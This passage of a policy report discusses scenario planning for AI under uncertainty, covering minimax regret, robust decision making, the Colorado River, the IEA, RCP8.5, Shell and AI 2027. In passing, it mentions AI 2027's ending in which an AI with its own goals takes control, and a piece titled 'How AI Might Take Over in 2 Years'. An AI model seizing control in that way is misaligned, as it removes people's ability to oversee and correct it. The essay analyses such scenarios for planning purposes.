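The calculation assumes that the policy does not change the probabilities. Sarma and colleagues point out that a decision-maker can learn little from a 20% forecast about whether a given action would raise or lower that figure. Suppose a sceptic gives rapid progress a 5% probability and divides the rest as the economists do. Waiting then has an expected cost of 35.4, compared with 39.5 for staged preparation. If the staged measures also reduced the probability of rapid progress to 2%, their expected cost would fall to 33.8, and the sceptic should choose them over waiting.

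### How the choice of options changes the answer

Minimax regret needs no probabilities, which makes it attractive to people who distrust them. But it is sensitive to what is in the table. Suppose someone adds a ban on large training runs, which would cost 300 under slow or moderate progress and 50 under rapid progress. The best possible result under rapid progress is now 50 instead of 150, so every other policy's regret there rises by 100:

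| Policy | Largest regret before | Largest regret after |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency programme | 110 | 110 |
| Staged preparation | 70 | 170 |
| Waiting | 350 | 450 |
| Ban on large training runs | – | 300 |

Adding the ban to the list has reversed the order of the other policies, so the emergency programme now ranks first, even though their costs are unchanged and nobody using this rule would choose the ban. Zachary (2016), in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, calls this a "dubious property" of the method. Ranking policies by expected cost or worst cost does not have this property.

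Adding a scenario can have the same effect. In a fourth class, criminals obtain powerful open models, and the three original policies cost 120, 250 and 300. Staged preparation has a regret of 130 there, so the emergency programme wins again, even if the chance of such misuse is one in a million. Removing rapid progress from the original table would make waiting the best policy in every remaining scenario, with no regret. Whoever draws up the table can therefore influence the decision without changing any costs. Publishers can show this by repeating the calculation with each scenario and each policy left out in turn, and reporting when the winner changes.

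Zachary also proved that when the decision is how much of something to buy, two extreme scenarios usually determine the answer. The proof requires convex costs, meaning roughly that each further step away from the best amount costs more than the last. The other scenarios don't affect the answer unless they become more extreme than those two.

Britain's electricity planners used minimax regret to decide how much generating capacity to secure for the winter of 2019–20. National Grid, which ran the system, used 19 scenarios and variants, and priced new capacity at £49,000 per megawatt per year and unmet demand at £17,000 per megawatt-hour. Zachary found that the method gave a figure of 47.8 gigawatts, and that two minor variants, one with low demand and one with a cold winter, determined this result. The planners would have reached the same figure by giving the low-demand variant a 68% probability,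 the cold one 32% and all the others zero.

Equal weights on all 19 scenarios gave 48.0 gigawatts. The difference of 0.2 gigawatts would cost about £10 million a year, which is small for a national grid. The methods gave similar results because the scenarios were fairly evenly spaced and their cost curves had similar shapes. Sets of AI scenarios are often less evenly spaced, and "Take-Off", the only high-capability scenario in the UK government's 2026 set, could easily determine the result on its own. *The Scenario Culture* (2019) objects more generally that the regret-based method gives unlikely scenarios as much influence as likely ones and that avoiding regret is a poor reason for a decision.

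### Robust decision making

Planners usually agree on a forecast and then look for the best policy. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed *robust decision making* for cases in which nobody can agree on the forecast. They start with a policy and search for the futures in which it fails:

1. The people involved agree on what they can do, what they cannot control and what would count as success. They propose a policy.
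2. Analysts use a computer model to simulate the policy in hundreds or thousands of futures.
3. They look for the conditions that the failures have in common.
4. The group revises the policy to deal with those conditions, compares the costs and benefits of the alternatives, and repeats the process.

RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes this as a cycle that continues until the decision-makers settle on a robust strategy. They can leave probabilities until the end, when they have to judge whether the remaining failures are likely enough to be worth preventing.

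The third step is called *scenario discovery*, because the conditions that cause failure become the scenarios. Kwakkel (2018), in *A generalized many-objective optimization approach for scenario discovery*, describes two measures of how well a set of conditions fits the failures. *Coverage* is the share of all failures that meet the conditions. *Density* is the share of futures meeting the conditions that are failures. Suppose a policy fails in 200 of 1,000 simulated futures:

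| Conditions | Futures that meet them | Failures among these | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI improves quickly | 400 | 192 | 96% | 48% |
| AI improves quickly and the government has few evaluators | 180 | 150 | 75% | 83% |
| Both, and anyone can obtain the best AI | 50 | 48 | 24% | 96% |

The broadest conditions include nearly every failure but also many successes. Failure is almost certain under the narrowest conditions, but they miss three quarters of the failures. The middle row is probably the most useful because it identifies something the government can change. Kwakkel adds a third measure, the number of drivers in the conditions, because people struggle to use a scenario that depends on ten of them. The common search algorithm mainly raises density, so analysts have to deal with coverage and simplicity afterwards. Kwakkel proposes optimizing all three at once.

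Like a share of configurations, a density of 83% is not a probability, because the simulated futures need not be equally likely.

### The Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies water to about 40 million people in the United States, and both its flow and demand for its water are hard to predict. In a study with seven states, completed in 2012, the Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the main dams, used robust decision making. The planners combined 1,959 sequences of river flow with six levels of demand and two ways of operating the reservoirs, which made 23,508 futures up to 2060.

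One goal was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, above 1,000 feet. Scenario discovery showed that existing management was vulnerable when the river's long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year while also averaging less than 13 million for eight years. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.) Water managers can observe both quantities, which makes this scenario easier to use than a story about a dry century.

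The planners then tested four packages of measures such as conservation, desalination and wastewater reuse. Each package introduced its next measure only when lake levels or recent river flows fell below a threshold. In futures with declining supply, the two packages that best protected Lake Mead cost $5.5–7.5 billion a year. A package that favoured the environment cost $4.75–5.25 billion but protected the lake less well.

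Evan Bloom extended the analysis in 2015 and found a threshold like the one in the invented table. If the chance of a severe decline in supply reached about 30%, the measures in the study would probably not be enough, and the region would need larger changes such as water markets or new pricing. Planners who disagreed about whether the chance was 5% or 20% could still have agreed on what to do first.

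The definition of success matters as much as the number of futures. A policy that seems robust because it meets its target in 95% of futures may still fail disastrously in the other 5%. *Interactive and Multimetric Robustness Tradeoffs in the Colorado River Basin* found that choosing policies for Lake Mead by a single type of robustness measure led to severe and unexpected shortages.

### Applications to AI

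Governments and institutes have begun to use parts of this approach for AI, mostly without the simulations. *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (Aldane, 2026) reports that the government advises civil servants to test a plan against each scenario, see where it fails and look for actions that are useful in several. This resembles the RAND cycle, but with five futures instead of 23,508. Five scenarios are enough to expose a weakness but too few to show which combination of conditions causes it.

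More simulations would help only if people trusted the model that produced them. Water planners have a detailed model of the Colorado River's reservoirs, but Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that no validated model connects AI capabilities to their effects on society.

Strictly, an action has no regret only if it is the best choice in every scenario, and none of the three policies in the invented table meets this definition. Some AI proposals use the term more loosely. For example, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes a meeting at which members of Congress and outside experts discussed warning signs of AGI and "no-regrets" actions for the US government. The phrase usually means an action whose regret is small in every scenario, and people who support such an action should say how small.

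A strategy can be robust across many scenarios and still fail in the one its critics fear most. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States put avoiding disaster first, whatever course AI takes, and keep as many long-term options open as possible. The strategy does not aim to win the race to advanced AI or to slow it down. It could work well if the main danger is a hostile state with better weapons. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, however, an AI with its own goals takes control, and resilience alone would probably not stop it.

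### RAND's advice and its triggers

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use AGI forecasts to structure scenarios rather than as dates to plan around. They compare AGI to a war over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001. Defence planners prepare for such events without first agreeing on a probability, because they are plausible and would have severe consequences.

Planners have limited budgets, so they cannot prepare fully for every plausible scenario. The threshold calculation gives them a minimum standard. If a plan costs $1 billion and would prevent $100 billion of damage, it is worth having when the chance of needing it is above 1%. Many people who disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive could accept that.

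Sarma and colleagues also match policies to different kinds of evidence. Security measures should respond to what AI systems have been shown to do, even before companies release those systems. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts. Help for workers can respond to actual job losses, but governments have to start building retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance before the losses appear, because this takes years.

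They give two example triggers for reassessing longer timelines: AI systems that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, and AI that has substantially automated more than half of AI research. By early December 2026, public evidence had not clearly shown that either had been met.

The software trigger is close. Faisal reported a one-week horizon, and one more doubling would bring that to two weeks. However, real projects are harder than test tasks because requirements change and other people have to approve the work.

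The research trigger is harder to judge. If AI alone speeds up Anthropic's progress 1.7 times, as Lifland and colleagues estimate, Amdahl's law implies that at least 41% of the original work has become faster (1 − 1/1.7). The true share could be above or below half, and work can become faster without being automated. The AI Futures Project uses a more precise milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Outsiders would struggle to observe that too. Sarma and colleagues want companies to monitor the automation of their own research, but warn that competition may discourage companies from sharing the results.

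A trigger should also leave enough time to act. Suppose a government needs a year to set up an emergency programme and wants it ready when AI can do month-long software projects, or about 160 hours of work. With the 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal reported, the time horizon grows about tenfold in a year, since 2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10. The government should therefore start setting up the programme when the horizon reaches 16 hours. METR's rough estimate for February 2026 was already 12 hours, so on these assumptions a government that waits until AI can do multiweek projects will be late.

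Sarma and colleagues warn against "trip wires" that set off a fixed response, because the importance of a new capability depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. AI has already passed professional examinations and scored near the maximum on difficult benchmarks without much change in policy. But this also shows how easily governments ignore a milestone when they have promised nothing in advance. They could commit to holding a review within a set time after AI appears to reach a milestone, while leaving the outcome open. A review takes little effort, so they need not wait for proof that AI has reached the milestone.

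### Bland policies, expensive policies and adaptation

Critics complain that a policy designed to work in every scenario will not work very well in any of them. The Colorado study offers some support for this. One of its four packages contained only the measures shared by the reliability and environmental packages. It was the easiest to agree on and limited costs, but it limited how much the region could reduce its vulnerability. The package that included every measure offered the most protection, but it risked the highest costs and contained measures that some groups might have refused.

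A robust policy may be an ambitious one, however, if acting too late does much more harm than acting too early. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) ranks climate policies by minimax regret across different structures for economic models, and concludes that the robust choice is to cut emissions faster. The comparison is less clear for AI. Sarma and colleagues list several harms of premature regulation, including rules that favour large companies and research that nobody starts, and these harms are easy to overlook because they are hard to measure.

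Supporters of adaptive planning reply that a government can start with cheap measures and decide in advance what would make it do more, instead of choosing one fixed policy for every future. In the Colorado simulations, keeping the existing policy led to high regret in dry futures, and building everything led to high regret in wet ones. The strategies that added measures when thresholds were crossed were more balanced, though they still built too little in the driest futures and too much in the wettest.

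The current plans for the river go further in this direction. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) judges each option by how widely it meets its goals and by the river flows that would make it fail. According to RiverWare (2026), the planners simulated each option with 400 sequences of river flow. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) proposes a ten-year framework under which officials would normally write new operating rules every two years. If they expected Lake Mead to fall below 1,000 feet, they would have to consult on further cuts.

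This flexibility exists partly because the seven states had not reached a long-term deal after four years of talks. The government therefore proposed a process for making decisions instead of a long-term set of rules. The analysis done in 2012 was good, but it still left open who would go without water. The bureau concedes that the measures of the past two decades were not robust enough to stop the reservoirs from falling, and that in critically dry futures even unprecedented cuts may not be enough.

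Adaptive planning also depends on noticing change early enough to respond. In the invented table, suppose the government waits but watches for rapid progress, with no false alarms. The cost under rapid progress is 170 if it notices early enough and 500 if it doesn't. With the economists' 14% weight on rapid progress, watching is cheaper than staged preparation if the warning works at least 49% of the time. With the updated weight of 39%, the warning has to work at least 77% of the time. As rapid progress becomes more likely, the warning must be more reliable, and the case for paying for some preparation in advance gets stronger.

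## Why sets shrink to one reference case, and what prevents it

Warning signs are of little use to officials who have already settled on one expected future. This can happen even with a carefully built scenario set, because readers pick a *reference case*, the scenario they treat as the expected future whether or not its authors intended that. Some pick the middle scenario, some the first one they see, and some whichever is labeled "baseline".

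Peter Schwartz, who ran scenario planning at the oil company Shell in the 1980s, warned in *The Art of the Long View* (1991) that people given three scenarios tend to treat the middle one as a forecast. Similarly, the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson reported in 1989 that people were more likely to choose a product when it was the middle option than when it was at one end of the range.

A simple experiment could test whether people give an AI scenario more probability when it is in the middle of the set. One group would divide 100% among slow, moderate and rapid progress, and another among moderate, rapid and explosive progress. The second group has an extra scenario at the fast end, so it should give "rapid" the same probability as the first group or less. If it gives more, the middle position is probably the reason.

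The AI Futures Project's forecasting website by default showed a prediction based on Eli Lifland's estimates, and the project identified them as his in a note beside the graph. Several newspapers still attributed the prediction to the better-known Daniel Kokotajlo, according to the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). Because the note had not prevented the error, the project made Kokotajlo's estimates the default.

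Newspapers also compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the median in the new one. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2030 in January 2026. Starting from the year in the title of *AI 2027* instead of the 2028 median would overstate the change by about a year.

### The International Energy Agency

The International Energy Agency, which advises mostly rich countries on energy, publishes several scenarios in its annual *World Energy Outlook* and insists that none is a forecast. From 2010, its central scenario accounted for policies that governments had announced as well as those already in force. The campaign group Oil Change International argued in 2018 that governments and investors were using this scenario as a guide to the likely future.

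They would have been badly misled about solar power. In its 2010 outlook, the IEA projected that the world would have 180 gigawatts of solar panels by 2024. Matthieu Metayer, Christian Breyer and Hans-Josef Fell calculated in 2015 that the world had reached that level that January, nine years early. By the end of 2024 it had more than 1,800 gigawatts, ten times the projection.

Auke Hoekstra, a Dutch energy researcher, plotted successive IEA outlooks and showed that they kept projecting roughly constant annual solar installations while actual installations soared. The IEA's scenario left out policies nobody had announced yet, and later subsidies helped make solar panels cheap, but new policies alone are unlikely to explain such a regular error. A second scenario in which solar costs kept falling at their recent rate would have given readers a reason to doubt the first.

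The IEA also had a more cautious Current Policies Scenario, which counts only measures already in force. It dropped this scenario in 2020, when the pandemic made business as usual hard to imagine, and restored it in November 2025. In the restored scenario, oil demand rises to 113 million barrels a day by 2050, while in the Stated Policies Scenario, which succeeded the old central scenario, it peaks at about 102 million around 2030.

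People disagree about why the scenario came back. The IEA presented it as a way to cover more of the uncertainty about energy policy. Critics pointed to pressure from the United States, whose energy secretary, Chris Wright, had threatened that July to pull the country out of the agency unless it changed. Supporters of the oil industry had complained for years that without the scenario, the IEA made a peak in oil demand look too certain. These explanations could all be true, and it is impossible to tell from the timing alone which mattered most.

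Whatever the motive, the set now gives readers two views of where present policies might lead. The Current Policies Scenario assumes slower adoption of new technology than the central one, so the set still lacks a view of present policies with faster adoption, which a reader worried about another underestimate of solar power would need.

### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

In 2011, climate scientists published a high-emissions pathway called RCP8.5, named for the 8.5 watts per square metre of extra energy the Earth would be absorbing by 2100. In this pathway, carbon dioxide emissions roughly triple over the century and coal use rises fivefold. Its developers chose it to represent about the 90th percentile of the scenarios without climate policy then available. Carbon Brief's *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario* quotes their statement that "no likelihood or preference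 is attached" to any of the pathways.

Many scientists and journalists nevertheless called it "business as usual". In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026) blame this partly on poor communication between the energy modellers who write such scenarios and the climate scientists who use them. The mistake was easier to make in 2011, when emissions had just risen 30% in a decade and clean energy was expensive.

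In *Emissions*, a commentary in *Nature*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) urged researchers to stop presenting this worst case as the most likely outcome. Climate scientist Michael Mann objected the same day in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (Mann, 2020). He was partly concerned about how people would use the argument, and noted that an opinion article dismissing the need for rapid emissions cuts had already relied on a similar piece by Hausfather. Climate scientists at the blog RealClimate were happy to drop the phrase "business as usual" but did not think this changed much of substance.

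*RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020) defended the pathway on the grounds that its total emissions were within 1% of the historical total. That is weak evidence about 2100, because the pathways had barely separated by 2020 and several fitted the past well. The paper also argued that RCP8.5 was the best match up to mid-century under current and stated policies. It based that argument on IEA projections, which are also scenarios, and treated them as a forecast.

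The label distorted later debate in two ways. Measured against RCP8.5, policy and cheap technology seem to have cut expected warming by 1.7 °C. Hausfather and colleagues think the average of the old no-policy scenarios, about 3.5 °C, is a fairer starting point, which makes the reduction to 2.8 °C under current policies about 0.7 °C. They admit that nobody can know the true baseline. When researchers retired the pathway in 2026, President Trump announced that a UN committee had admitted its projections were wrong, although the pathway's developers had never called it a prediction.

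### What the newest climate scenarios change

The newest set of climate scenarios, for the CMIP7 project, has seven members. Hausfather (2026) explains in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* that the developers replaced codes such as SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, with plain names from "very low" to "high". They also dropped no-policy baselines. The medium scenario keeps policies at their 2025 level, while in the high one governments undo some of them.

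| | SSP5-8.5 (old set) | High (new set) | Medium (new set) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net carbon dioxide, 2024–2100, billion tonnes | About 7,600 | 3,820 | 2,814 |
| Median warming by 2100 | 4.7 °C | 3.3 °C | 2.9 °C |

The developers say that the medium scenario "should not be considered as a 'most likely' scenario" and assign no probabilities to any of the seven. But they do want people to use it as a benchmark for measuring the effects of stronger or weaker policies. Such a benchmark is useful, but a similar use turned RCP8.5 into a reference case.

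The new names could also confuse readers. The middle scenario of the seven, ranked by warming, is "medium-low", at 2.3 °C. A reader who picks the middle scenario will expect 0.6 °C less warming than one who picks "medium" by name, and neither the ranking nor the name indicates how likely a scenario is. Readers can also overlook the range of warming within a scenario. The high scenario has a median of 3.3 °C, but WCRP's *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* warns that it could still lead to more than 4 °C by 2100.

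It is too early to tell whether the changes will work, because the full emissions data came out only on 1 September 2026. In two or three years, researchers could count how many studies call the medium scenario "business as usual" or "expected" and compare that with how many described RCP8.5 the same way.

### Shell and the three miracles

Shell's planners wrote their first scenarios in 1971, but managers hardly changed their plans. Pierre Wack, who led the work, explained why in two 1985 articles in *Harvard Business Review*. One of the four scenarios repeated the company's existing view of the future. The others varied obvious uncertainties, such as economic growth and how much tax oil-producing countries would charge. Managers already knew these were uncertain and did not see what they were supposed to do about it.

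Wack's team then studied the future that managers were expecting, in which oil stayed cheap and supply kept up with rapidly growing demand. Instead of just offering alternatives, they worked out what else would have to be true. They called the result the "three-miracle" scenario:

- Oil companies would have to make large discoveries in every promising region at once. Shell's own exploration staff gave each region about a 30% chance.
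- Producing countries would have to pump as much as consumers wanted, even if they had no use for the money and inflation was eroding it. Saudi Arabia alone would have to supply 24 million barrels a day by 1985. It has never produced half that much crude oil in any year.
- With no spare capacity left anywhere, there could be no wars, strikes or serious accidents.

If discoveries in three regions were independent, a 30% chance in each would give only a 2.7% chance of all three (0.3³). The future the managers expected depended on many things all happening, but it had not seemed that way to them because it was so familiar. In October 1973 war broke out in the Middle East, Arab producers imposed an embargo, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months.

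Shell's experience is limited evidence that scenarios work, though people often cite it as proof. Most of the evidence comes from people who worked there, and nobody can say how Shell would have done without scenarios. Companies whose scenarios failed also had less reason to write about them. Comparing Shell's two rounds is still informative, because the company and many of the managers were the same.

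A ministry could apply Wack's method to whatever AI future it expects. If it expects gradual progress, it would have to explain why the time horizon stops doubling every few months, or why much more capable systems have little effect on its work. Neither would be a miracle, and Narayanan and Kapoor have argued for the second. If it expects *AI 2027*, it would have to explain why no bottleneck holds back more than 0.4% of AI research. Officials would learn from either list what to watch, and they might find they believe their reference case less than they thought.

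### When a scenario changes the future

A reference case, like any forecast or scenario, can influence the events it describes. This effect is called *reflexivity*. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling at regular intervals. The American semiconductor industry built its technology roadmaps around this trend. Companies invested to keep up with the roadmap because they expected their rivals to do so, and Moore himself called the result more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy.

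A small invented model shows how this could work in an AI race. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the United States and China race to build superintelligence if no official expects a race. For every 10 percentage points of probability that officials give to a race, they take precautions that make one 5 points more likely. If *b* is the probability officials believe, the actual probability is

p = 0.20 + 0.5b.

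When officials estimate the chance correctly, b = p, so p = 0.20/(1 − 0.5) = 40%. Their forecast is accurate, but half of that risk exists only because they believe in it. If fear of a race makes them negotiate instead, the sign of the 0.5 changes and p is 0.20/(1 + 0.5), or about 13%. The same warning can therefore make a race more or less likely, depending on how people respond to it.

Reflexivity also makes scenarios harder to grade. If the two countries do race, the writer who predicted it may have understood the world well, or may have helped cause the race.

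There is some evidence of reflexivity in AI, though it is hard to measure. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay arguing that AGI by 2027 was plausible and that the United States had to win the race to build it. He then started an investment fund based on this view, and in August 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the fund had more than $1.5 billion. So a story about AI's future did attract investment, but the amount was small compared with what the largest technology companies were already spending.

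In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI. This resembles Aschenbrenner's argument, but that does not establish that his essay persuaded the commission. The self-defeating effect also has some support, since three participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate became less worried once politicians and the public were paying attention.

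In AXRP's podcast interview *50* (2026), Lifland described people entering AI safety because of *AI 2027*. He thought they probably had a clearer picture of the danger than people who arrived by other routes. That may help them work together, but if they have all read the same story, they may also overlook the same alternatives. Sarma and colleagues raise a similar concern about forecasters and AI companies, whose shared social networks and incentives can lead them to the same errors.

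### A prize for rival scenarios

The AI Futures Project tried to prevent its own scenario, *AI 2027*, from dominating. On the scenario's *About Us* page, the project invites readers to debate and counter it. The project offers $2,500 for a high-quality alternative, $100 for finding an error, and at least $250 for changing the team's mind about an important forecast.

The results were modest. A few weeks after publication, Kokotajlo and colleagues highlighted one alternative, Yitzi's *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, in which a stock market crash, conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the intelligence explosion into the next decade. *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* accepts most of *AI 2027*'s technical assumptions and describes the differences as mainly political, so this report's definitions make it a branch rather than a rival.

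Lifland told AXRP that people had submitted alternative scenarios, but that they were less exciting than the team had hoped. He was disappointed by how little good work built on *AI 2027*, given how much attention it received. Neither his account nor the earlier round-up mentions a payment for an alternative scenario, so the public evidence does not show whether anyone won the prize.

The reward was small for the work involved. At $50 an hour, it would pay for 50 hours. In early 2024, more than a year before publication, Lifland wrote a first draft of what became *AI 2027*, and three people eventually worked on it full-time. A critic with a good argument could reach readers much sooner with an ordinary blog post, as several did.

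The prize also rewarded quality without requiring entries to have different premises from the main scenario. One of the project's three examples of qualifying work was *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*, which, judging by its title, would do little to represent slow progress. A better offer would list the main scenario's premises and pay people to write a good scenario that drops one of them. It would also pay a few chosen critics an advance, since only people with money or free time can work for months in the hope of a prize.

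The project had more luck with bets. It bet Diego Basch $100 at even odds that AI would reach its "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit bet $800 against the project's $100 that *AI 2027* would prove less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*. The project breaks even on that bet if it has a one in nine chance of winning. Bets make people state how strongly they disagree, but Kokotajlo and colleagues found that most offers were about whether there would be an intelligence explosion in 2027 or 2028. They asked for conditional bets about what would happen if there was one. Conditional bets would be more useful for distinguishing branches, while bets on whether the explosion happens are better for distinguishing rivals.

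### AI Pathways and the AI Scenarios Network

The Foresight Institute thought that discussion of AI concentrated on a few futures with AGI, short timelines or centralised control, while alternatives came up often but remained vague. So its AI Pathways project describes two of these alternatives in detail: Tool AI, which aims for many of the benefits of AGI without autonomous systems, and d/acc, short for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration.

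Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote both scenarios but consulted 13 people on each, with no overlap between the two lists, which helped to separate the advice. The lists included people sympathetic to each idea. For example, Vitalik Buterin, who coined the term d/acc, contributed to that pathway. But on their own, the two hopeful pathways would be a poor set for testing policies, because neither represents a future in which AI companies ignore them.

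The institute also worked with the forecasting site Metaculus to publish questions about milestones in each future, and offered $5,000 to the eight people who wrote the best comments. The prize encourages people to explain their reasoning, and readers can see which steps forecasters find doubtful. The exercise does not give a probability for either pathway. The questions would be more informative if forecasters also estimated each milestone's chances under a rival scenario such as *AI 2027*.

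Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, founded the AI Scenarios Network as an informal study group. Researchers from civil society organisations met regularly to share ideas and criticise each other's drafts, and CFG took part while developing its own scenarios. This kind of review can catch a contradiction before publication with very little effort.

Regular meetings can also make scenarios more alike. CFG got comments from the *AI 2027* team and had also studied Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario. If five organisations change their drafts to satisfy the same persuasive critic, their agreement is no longer independent evidence. The network could reduce this risk by having each group write down its drivers and premises before the first meeting and publish any later changes. Comparing how far apart the scenarios were before and after the discussion would then show whether criticism had improved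 the set or merely narrowed it.

### Britain's "shared baseline"

The UK Government Office for Science wants its 2026 scenarios to serve as a "shared baseline" for thinking about AI across government. In her foreword, Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, says this would make long-term planning more consistent and coherent. The baseline is the whole set of five scenarios, so departments can share it without all expecting the same future.

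Departments need a common basis for their plans. The finance ministry might forecast tax revenue from "Augmented Growth", where the economy booms and most people keep their jobs, while the welfare department prepares for the mass unemployment of "Take-Off". Each plan might be sensible on its own, but the government would be counting on tax from people it also expected to support through unemployment. If both departments test their plans against all five scenarios, ministers can compare the results and notice the conflict.

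Departments that all use the same set also risk sharing its gaps, such as the lack of a future with very capable AI and low adoption. If 20 departments each test a policy against the same five futures, the government has still considered only five futures. GO-Science also wants the scenarios to challenge orthodox thinking, which will become harder if they become the orthodoxy.

The way the scenarios are presented could narrow the set further. The summary sorts them into three trajectories, in which AI progress has slowed, continued or taken off. A hurried official may well settle on "continued", which is the middle option and sounds like no change. One of GO-Science's key findings is that the market for the most advanced AI is expected to remain highly concentrated, and readers could easily treat that as a forecast.

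Moore's law worked as a shared baseline partly because chip companies could invest to make it come true. The British government has no such control over the speed of AI progress. It would be safer to share definitions, data and a minimum set of scenarios, then require each department to add one scenario of its own that contradicts an assumption in the set. GO-Science already encourages departments to develop more specific versions of its scenarios, so this would be a small extra step. GO-Science could collect the additions each year and use the best in the next edition.

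GO-Science reports that departments have used its earlier scenarios widely and that demand is steady. A better test of the shared baseline would be whether departments changed any plans after using it, and whether different departments found different weaknesses.

### Rules for publishing a set

The cases above suggest several rules, but hardly anyone has tested them on readers of scenarios.

| Rule | Evidence |
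|---|---|
| Do not call any scenario "baseline" or "business as usual" | The history of RCP8.5; no experiment |
| Do not rely on a disclaimer to correct a misleading title or default | The AI Futures Project's website and title; no experiment |
| Avoid three steps along one scale | Schwartz's advice and experiments with shoppers |
| State what the expected future requires | Shell's experience, mostly as told by insiders |
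| Have people who believe in a rival scenario write it | Experiments on sincere dissent, though not on scenarios |
| Give rivals equal detail | Experiments on short descriptions |
| Set dates for revision | Scenarios that went out of date; no comparison of schedules |

Scenario names should describe what happens, as "Plateau" does, without suggesting how likely it is. A date in the title encourages people to treat the story as a prediction of that date. Lifland told AXRP that the name *AI 2027* made readers focus on timelines more than the team had anticipated. On a website, publishers can also show the scenarios in a different order to each visitor, so that the same one doesn't always come first.

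The number of scenarios matters less than how they differ. Wack recommended three: the expected future, with its weak points exposed, and two others based on different views of the world. These do not run from low to high, so there is no obvious middle. Four scenarios can still produce a reference case if they lie on one scale. In the OECD's set, "progress continues" sounds like the default even though none of the four is exactly in the middle. Most readers will probably remember no more than four or five scenarios that differ on several drivers, though this is a judgement, not an experimental result.

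Separate authorship matters most when a team cannot imagine a good alternative to its own view. Lifland said the *AI 2027* team tried for some time to write a hopeful ending that did not depend on solving alignment within a few months, but could not make one seem realistic. Perhaps no realistic version exists, or it needs a premise that the team rejects. A team with other premises would be better placed to find out. The team added the second ending partly to avoid seeming too confident, but an ending by the same people on the same premises could only partly achieve that.

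Equal detail means that each scenario, whatever its probability, covers the same years, reports the same indicators and has an equally skilled writer. Scott Alexander's rewriting probably contributed a lot to the success of *AI 2027*, and a rival scenario published as a dry table would be at a disadvantage however good its reasoning. Slow scenarios need particular care because less happens in them. A writer could follow the same hospital or tax office through every scenario, so that readers can picture a world in which AI changes it very little.

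The most detailed scenarios are the easiest to put off revising. Kokotajlo's median forecast had slipped from 2027 to 2028 before *AI 2027* came out, but the team kept the original date. Lifland explained that moving events by a year or two, or changing the speed of the intelligence explosion, would have required a lot of rewriting. Climate scientists have had the same difficulty on a longer timescale. They finished the previous generation of scenarios between 2015 and 2017, and several of the projected years had passed by the time the IPCC's main report appeared in 2021.

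GO-Science wrote its first AI scenarios in 2023, published them in April 2025 and replaced them in June 2026. For a subject that moves this fast, a publisher could review the weights and indicators every three months and the premises every year. The yearly review should be able to add or withdraw scenarios, and should include people from outside the original team. Otherwise the team may keep adjusting the dates of its favourite scenario without asking whether it is still the right one. The publisher should also announce in advance its rule for withdrawing scenarios, so that nobody can present the withdrawal of an extreme scenario as a failed forecast.
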